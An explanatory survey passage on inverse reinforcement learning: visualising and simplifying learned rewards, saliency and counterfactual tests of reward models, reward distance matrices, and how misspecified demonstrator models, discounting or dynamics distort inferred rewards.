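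Their first test used a 10-by-10 grid with a reward of 1 at a goal in the top-right corner. They disguised this reward with three kinds of shaping, based on the distance to the goal, the negative of that distance, and random numbers. Both types of cost recovered something close to the original in all three cases. They also recovered a reward that favours a diagonal path to the goal.

Minimising the average of |r| doesn't always give the clearest picture. In the corridor, the absolute values add up to 1 for the original, 8.6 for version A and 0.51 for version B. Version B has the lowest total of all the equivalent rewards, so this method would select it, even though its picture shows no goal. In a corridor of ten or more squares, the small penalties would add up to more than 1, and the original would have the lowest total.

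Even then, all three corridor rewards would lead to the same picture, so comparisons would still be fair. This isn't guaranteed for every cost function, because Skalse and Abate note that a class of equivalent rewards may not have a unique smallest member under some measures of size. The smallest member is unique if size is the square root of the sum of squares, but Skalse and colleagues left such minimal forms out of their large comparison because they take too much computation.

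Simplification helped less with learned rewards. In the grids, rewards learned from comparisons still looked noisy afterwards, and those learned by AIRL were even further from the true reward. The learned rewards differed from the true one by more than potential shaping.

Jenner and Gleave also tested a car that has to climb a hill. The task has infinitely many possible moves, so they plotted the reward over time during five expert episodes. Simplification made the curves clearer but left some noise. The same procedure had recovered clean curves from simple shaped versions of the true reward, so they concluded that the remaining noise probably came from errors in the learned reward rather than from the simplification.

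One suggestion is to produce several simplified versions of the reward, each using a different cost function, and let the user choose. The original and simplified rewards may still give different results in practice, because shaping can make a reward easier or harder to train on even though it doesn't change the best policy.

Another approach is to learn the reward in a readable form, such as a decision tree. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) warns that this can reduce performance, and instead explains rewards of any form after they have been learned.

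### Testing what a neural reward responds to

A reward that takes images as input has too many possible inputs to plot. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) tried two kinds of saliency map, which highlight the parts of an image that affect the reward most. One calculates how much a tiny change in each pixel affects the reward. The other blurs one region at a time and records the effect. They then tested their interpretations on images edited by hand.

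Michaud and colleagues trained each reward network directly on the true rewards for an expert's moves, which should be easier than learning from human behaviour. In one grid, the goal appeared at random in the top-left or bottom-right corner, and the agent earned 1 for reaching it. The correct calculation uses the image before the move to find the goal, and the image after it to check whether the agent is covering the goal. But the saliency map showed that the network relied almost entirely on the image after the move. They guessed that it gave a reward of 1 whenever no goal was visible.

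The results on altered inputs supported this. With the goal removed from the image, the network's output was close to 1, although the correct reward was 0. With two goals in the image and the agent on one of them, the output was close to 0 instead of 1. Adding many more goals made the output negative.

Even so, this reward trained good policies, including in a new grid with two goals. Covering one of the two goals leaves fewer visible, so the agent's reward still rises. The network would fail badly if the grid contained an object that destroyed the goals, because the agent would head for that object.

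In the video game Seaquest, the most salient region for the reward network was the score display. The score changes when the player earns a point, so the network could detect rewards without learning how the game works. In Breakout, the score changes one step too late to help, and the network tracked the ball instead. Michaud and colleagues recommend removing the score when testing reward learning on such games.

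Hiding the score made the Seaquest network's output much noisier, but policies trained on that output still learned something. They scored 540, compared with 934 for policies trained on the true reward. With the score visible, the figures were 712 and 1,746, so the network did no worse relative to the true reward without its main cue. Saliency maps give equal importance to all changes in the output, including those that don't affect the best policy, so a saliency map of version A of the corridor would highlight square 3.

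Two tools from 2026 apply similar tests to the reward models used to train chatbots, which score written answers. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) splits a score into contributions from each part of the network. To test whether a chart of these contributions explains the score, Nadaf swapped each part's activity between a better and a worse answer. In one example, the last layer made the largest contribution, but swapping part of the first layer changed the score most. The average rank correlation between contribution and effect was −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in another. These averages come from only three pairs of answers per model, but they are a good reason not to treat a contribution as a cause.

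*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests written explanations of a reward model's preferences, such as "this model prefers answers with numbered lists". Each test adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring of two answers and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. The explanation passes if the first answer's score rises and the second's falls. For one reward model, 36% of GPT-4o's explanations passed. A much smaller model reached 48% after training on the results of such tests.

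Altering the inputs would also work in the continuous maze of Kleine Buening and colleagues, where the agent's observation records which targets it has collected. AIRL learned a reward for collecting the targets in a fixed order. Someone could check for this without training a policy by changing the record for one target and comparing the rewards.

### Comparing many rewards with a distance matrix

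Many learned rewards are easier to compare in a matrix of pairwise distances than in a row of heat maps. The matrix below covers four rewards for the corridor. "Bonus" is the original plus 0.1 for each visit to square 3, and "first square" gives 1 for entering square 1 and nothing for entering square 5. The distances are STARC distances based on the canonical form in the table above, divided by 2 so that they range from 0 to 1.

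| | Original | Version A | Bonus | First square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.93 |
| Version A | 0 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.93 |
| Bonus | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.97 |
| First square | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0 |

The matrix shows that version A is equivalent to the original, though it looks different, and that "first square" is nearly the original's opposite. The bonus of 0.1 changes how some worse policies rank but not the best behaviour. With a bonus of 0.2, the distance rises to 0.39 and the best behaviour changes too, because going back and forth between squares 4 and 3 forever, starting from square 4, is worth 1.05, while finishing is worth 1.

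*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) uses the same scale and states that almost all pairs of rewards fall near a middle value of 0.5. With ordinary Euclidean distance, however, the middle value should be √2/2, or about 0.71, because two unit vectors at right angles are √2 apart. EPIC also gives 0.71 when the correlation is zero. A matrix full of values around 0.7 therefore means the rewards have almost nothing in common.

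When the true reward is unknown, Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping rewards from different methods or data by the distances between them. They argue that a larger group is more likely to be right because several methods arrived at a similar answer. Their bound on regret would also let someone study one reward closely and draw weaker conclusions about the rest of its group. But agreement is weak evidence if the rewards share an error. For example, ten rewards learned from the fixed lava maze could form a tight group and all miss the same two goals.

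### What a figure needs to state

A reward map should label its lightest and darkest colours with their original values, and all the maps in a series should use the same scale. If the method can't recover the scale, the caption should state that the units are arbitrary. Units matter for neural rewards too, since one of the two models Nadaf tested typically separated good and bad answers by 4 to 10 units and the other by 0.02 to 0.10.

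The caption should also state whether the map shows the raw reward, a canonical form or a simplified version. For a canonical form, it should give the discount factor and fixed policy, and for a simplified version, the cost function used to simplify the reward. The caption of a distance matrix should state the environment for STARC distances or the coverage distribution for EPIC distances.

A second map could show uncertainty as the standard deviation of each square's reward under the posterior. If a method returns a single estimate, a figure could show several runs side by side, as Kleine Buening and colleagues did with three runs of their maze experiment. This shows how much the result varies between runs, but not the errors that all the runs share.

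Unvisited squares need a mark such as hatching, but demonstrations can still provide evidence about them. If the demonstrator walked past a square without stepping onto it, that is some evidence that the square isn't a goal. Comparing the posterior's spread on each square with the prior's would show which squares the demonstrations provided information about.

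## What happens when the demonstrator or the dynamics are modelled wrongly

Every recovery result so far assumes a particular rule for how the demonstrator turns a reward into behaviour, but people don't follow any of the standard rules exactly. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) cites work by Orsini and colleagues, who found observable differences between human data and data generated from these rules.

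### Splitting behaviour into planning and reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what a learner can infer if it doesn't know the planner, the rule that turns the demonstrator's reward into a policy. The planner includes all of the demonstrator's biases and mistakes. The learner sees only the policy and has to split it into a planner and a reward.

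Any reward fits any policy, because the planner might ignore the reward and always produce that policy. If the demonstrator walks to square x, for example, all of these explanations fit:

- The demonstrator wants to reach x and plans well.
- The demonstrator wants to avoid x and plans as badly as possible.
- The demonstrator wants nothing and walks to x out of habit.
- The demonstrator enjoys each of these particular steps for its own sake and never looks ahead.

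Without any assumption about the planner, the learner can't even guard against the worst outcomes. Armstrong and Mindermann use a 2017 result by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy the learner follows, some reward it can't rule out gives that policy at least half of the largest possible regret.

Preferring the simplest explanation does little to narrow the choice, because very different explanations can be almost equally simple. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Running the planner on the reward produces the policy, so the shortest program for the policy is at most slightly longer than the shortest program for any pair that explains the behaviour. A few more lines turn the policy into the "habit" explanation or the "enjoys each step" explanation, so both are close to the shortest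 possible. Reversing the planner and the reward also takes only a few lines, so "wants to avoid x and plans badly" is about as simple as "wants x and plans well".

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that an explanation of human behaviour that people would find reasonable is longer than the simplest one, because it has to describe human biases in detail. For anchoring, where an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for something, it would have to include why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Much of this detail can't come from the policy alone, since people disagree about which behaviour is rational and sometimes change their own minds. Their argument for the conjecture is mostly qualitative.

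### Whether more environments help

According to Armstrong and Mindermann, observing the policy in more environments can't resolve this ambiguity. Whether that is true depends on which planners the learner considers.

Suppose the learner knows that the demonstrator plans optimally but not how many moves ahead it looks. In maze 2, where y is two moves away and x is twelve, the demonstrator goes to y. One explanation is that x is worth 1, y is worth 0.7 and the demonstrator looks far enough ahead to consider both. Another is that x is still worth 1 but y is worth only 0.1, and the demonstrator looks just five moves ahead, so x doesn't enter the decision. The learner then builds a maze where y is one move away and x is five. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first demonstrator goes to y (a discounted value of 0.63 against 0.59) and the second goes to x (0.59 against 0.09), so one more demonstration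 distinguishes the two explanations.

A second environment can also rule out the "enjoys each step" explanation. If the demonstrator turns left on a square where they turned right before the walls moved, rewards for individual steps can't explain both choices unless those rewards also depend on the maze's layout.

But if the learner allows every planner, no choice of environments is enough to identify the reward. For any planner p, Armstrong and Mindermann define a reversed planner −p, which does with a reward R what p would do with −R. The pair (−p, −R) behaves exactly like (p, R) in every maze. Each demonstration is equally likely under both, so their relative odds never change. Demonstrations can't rule out the "habit" explanation either. Its planner can contain a short program that works out what someone who wants x would do, so it doesn't need a separate habit for every new maze.

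*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares different preferences that explain the same behaviour with two physical theories that make the same predictions. No data can separate the theories, but either one will do for prediction. The choice between preferences matters in practice, because one could lead a robot to help someone reach an outcome and another could lead it to keep them away.

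### Replies to the argument

The reviews NeurIPS (2018) published with the paper contain two main objections. One reviewer complained that the paper made strong claims about human behaviour without any experiments on people. Another pointed out that the regret result was essentially the earlier one by Everitt and colleagues, and that the complexity assumption needed more support. This reviewer found the reply on complexity convincing and raised the paper's score. Neither objection affects the reversed pair, which follows directly from the definition of a planner.

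The practical response is to restrict the planner, as all the methods in the earlier sections do. Armstrong and Mindermann also favour this approach, and call the restrictions normative assumptions because they state what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which observation alone can't establish. People often agree about each other's mistakes, so they must already share some of these assumptions. Even the weak assumption that the demonstrator isn't trying to fail lets the learner discard the reversed planner.

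Armstrong and Mindermann also discuss starting from a noisily rational planner and adapting it to fit a demonstrator's systematic mistakes. Another idea is to treat biases as a sensible use of limited thinking time, which would make some planners more likely than others. They consider this extremely difficult in practice.

### Which errors are harmless

The planner the learner settles on may still be wrong. Skalse and Abate study a learner with unlimited data from one environment. The learner assumes a different planner from the one the demonstrator uses, and returns a reward that would produce the observed policy under the assumed planner. The table shows which demonstrators such a learner can handle. The second column requires the recovered reward to have the same best policies as the true one, and the third requires it to rank all policies correctly.

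| Learner assumes | Best policies are right for | Full ranking is right for |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal demonstrator | no other type | no other type |
| Boltzmann demonstrator | anyone who sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | Boltzmann demonstrators at any temperature |
| Entropy-regularised demonstrator | a class with no simple description | entropy-regularised demonstrators at any temperature |

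The Boltzmann assumption is the easiest to satisfy, because the learner only needs the demonstrator's most frequent action to be the best one. An entropy-regularised demonstrator can fail to meet even this condition. Suppose that at a fork, the left path is worth 1 and the right path leads to a junction with ten routes worth 0.5 each. With a temperature of 1 and no discounting, the bonus for random choices raises the value of going right to 0.5 + ln 10, or about 2.8. The demonstrator therefore goes right 86% of the time, and a learner that assumes a Boltzmann demonstrator wrongly concludes that the right path has the better reward.

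None of the three assumptions is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate measure the resulting error in the inferred reward with a STARC distance, which runs from 0 to 1. They prove that no bound below 0.5 can be guaranteed, however small the mistake in the discount factor or the dynamics.

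Potential shaping explains why a tiny mistake can do great damage. If the true discount factor is 0.9 and the learner assumes 0.89, the learner can't detect shaping calculated with 0.89. Under the true discount factor, this shaping leaves a change of 0.01 times the expected potential of the next state. The potential can be any size, so the change can outweigh the real reward. Skalse and Abate note that a learner may avoid this problem if it considers only a limited set of rewards, though the set must include the true one. For example, if only one move in the environment has a reward, the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are best.

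A third theorem concerns small errors in the observed policy. A demonstrator who very slightly prefers x and one who very slightly prefers to avoid it both move almost at random, so a tiny error in measuring their behaviour can make one look like the other. Skalse and Abate prove that such cases can arise with any planner whose policies change smoothly with the reward, including the two noisy ones. The theorem describes the worst case, and this example wouldn't arise with a demonstrator known to have a strong preference.

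### A harmless error that becomes harmful

The table applies to one environment at a time. An error that is harmless in each of two mazes can still cause a mistake when the learner combines evidence from both.

Suppose x is worth 1 and y is worth 0.7, and the demonstrator takes the better path 90% of the time, however much better it is. The learner assumes a Boltzmann demonstrator with β = 7.8, so it interprets a 90% preference as a difference in value of 0.28. In maze 2, the demonstrator usually goes to y. In another maze, x is only four moves away and y is still two, and the demonstrator usually goes to x. The learner identifies the better path in both mazes.

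But the only rewards that fit both results are about 1.51 for x and 0.87 for y. The learner therefore estimates that y is worth 58% as much as x, when the true figure is 70%. In a third maze, where y is two moves away and x is six, the learner goes to x and earns 0.53 instead of the 0.57 it would have earned at y. More demonstrations in the first two mazes would not remove this small loss.

This demonstrator behaves like a Boltzmann demonstrator whose β changes from maze to maze. The learner can allow for that by estimating a separate β for each maze, but it can then use only the direction of each preference. From the first two mazes, the learner can infer that y is worth between 35% and 81% as much as x. This range contains the true value, but the learner needs more mazes to narrow it.

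### Wrong discounting

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of someone at a gym who can exercise or go home. Exercising gives a reward of −16, then 30 one step later when they enjoy the benefits. Going home gives 0.

With a discount factor of 0.5, exercising is worth −16 + 0.5 × 30 = −1, so the demonstrator goes home. Suppose the learner knows that the benefits are worth 30 but wrongly assumes a discount factor of 0.9. It calculates that the benefits add 27 and concludes that exercise itself has a reward of −27 or lower. Now suppose the choice is between the same exercise and cleaning the house, with no later benefits from either, and cleaning has a known reward of −20. The demonstrator would rather exercise, but the wrong discount factor leads the learner to predict that they would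 rather clean.

Observing that choice would reveal the mistake. If the demonstrator picks exercise over cleaning, its reward must be at least −20, which contradicts the earlier limit of −27. A learner that treats the discount factor as unknown can also infer that it is at most two thirds. A learner that assumes a noisy demonstrator would find no outright contradiction and settle on a compromise, so it needs to check how well the estimate fits each environment separately.

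People may not have a fixed discount factor. Behavioural research suggests that hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward after t steps the weight 1/(1 + kt), describes them better. With k = 1 and a membership fee of 1, joining the gym and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it looks better than staying away. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better. Only exponential discounting never causes such a change of mind.

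Skalse and Abate distinguish three ways a person can act when their preferences change over time. A resolute person joins the gym and exercises as planned, a naive person joins but then goes home, and a sophisticated person foresees going home and never joins. All three have the same reward and discounting. A learner that assumes an optimal demonstrator with exponential discounting would infer from the naive person paying and leaving that paying the fee isn't unpleasant.

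Skalse and Abate prove that, even when the discounting rule is known exactly, behaviour in nearly every environment with episodes of limited length leaves the reward too ambiguous to find the best policy under a different discounting rule. The exception is when both rules give the same relative weight to the next step, and even then some environments cause the problem. This matters to anyone who wants to use a reward learned from a person's impulsive choices to plan for them consistently. The theorems cover a single environment, so they don't show how much a second one would help.

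### The error term for an imperfect demonstrator

Villin and colleagues extend their guarantee to a demonstrator who acts on slightly wrong weights. The regret in candidate environment P is then at most a constant times

g(P)β² + ε_mis,

where the first term is the limit for a correct model and ε_mis is the demonstrator's own largest regret in any candidate environment. The first term shrinks with more demonstrations but the second doesn't.

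A wrong temperature is one case of this, because the learner can't distinguish it from a rescaling of the weights. The added term is then at most

ε_mis ≤ (η_E/η − 1)² × max over P of θᵀH_P θ,

where η_E is the demonstrator's true inverse temperature, η is the assumed one, θ is the true weight vector and H_P is the curvature. If the learner assumes 20 and the truth is 18, the first factor is 0.01. If the truth is 10, it is 0.25.

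Skalse and Abate count a wrong temperature as harmless, because rescaling the reward doesn't change how it ranks policies. Villin and colleagues include the entropy bonus in their regret, so the scale matters. The trained policy is too random if the reward is too small, and not random enough if it is too large. This error doesn't affect someone who only wants the best deterministic policy.

The proof covers only very small mistakes. The distance between the true weights and the ones the demonstrator acts on, multiplied by the constant R, must be at most 1. In the experiments R was 202,000, so for identifiable weights with a length of 1, the assumed temperature would have to be right to within about 0.0005%. The same slightly wrong weights must also explain the demonstrator's behaviour in every candidate environment, so the proof doesn't cover biases that depend on the layout.

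### Misjudged dynamics

Reward inference depends on the dynamics the demonstrator plans with. If the demonstrator has a false belief about the environment, a learner with a perfect model of the environment can still infer the wrong reward.

Suppose the learner opens a gap in a wall, so that x is now four moves away instead of twelve. The demonstrator, for whom y is worth 0.7, doesn't notice the gap and goes to y, two moves away. A learner that assumes an optimal, well-informed demonstrator infers that y is worth at least 0.81 (0.9²) times as much as x. This error is more likely with methods that choose environments, because they keep putting the demonstrator in unfamiliar places. Showing the demonstrator a map, or allowing practice before recording, would make such mistakes less likely.

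The learner can also be wrong about which options the demonstrator considered. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* cites work by Freedman and colleagues, who found that this mistake can be catastrophic. It also cites an algorithm by Viano and colleagues that reduces the effect of modelling the dynamics wrongly.

Changing only the starting state is safer than changing the dynamics. Skalse and Abate show that if two rewards rank all policies the same way from one set of starting states, they also do so from any other. This guarantee does not generally extend to new dynamics, even when the demonstrator is modelled correctly.

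### Computed demonstrators and people

Amin and Singh, Bajgar and colleagues, Kleine Buening and colleagues, and Villin and colleagues used simulated demonstrators to test their rules for choosing where to observe, so their tests don't show how well the rules would work with people.

The taxi drivers, the participants in CRED's user study and the robotics experts in He and Dragan's experiment were real people, but none of them gave demonstrations in environments that a learner had chosen.

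People may also behave differently in an environment built to be informative. A maze with a blocked goal and an odd detour could confuse someone who would walk confidently through a familiar building. Their choices would be more random at first and less so after practice. A learner that assumes a fixed temperature would wrongly infer a change in how much they care about the goals. Someone who realises that the walls move in response to their choices might also test the system or try to guess what the experimenter wants to see.

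An experimenter can check for some of these effects by repeating an early maze near the end of the session. The true reward and the maze are the same both times, so a consistent change in behaviour means the person has learned something or changed their approach. The experimenter can also include a few ordinary mazes. If the reward learned in the unusual mazes poorly predicts behaviour in the ordinary ones, either the model of the demonstrator is wrong or the person behaves differently in unusual mazes.
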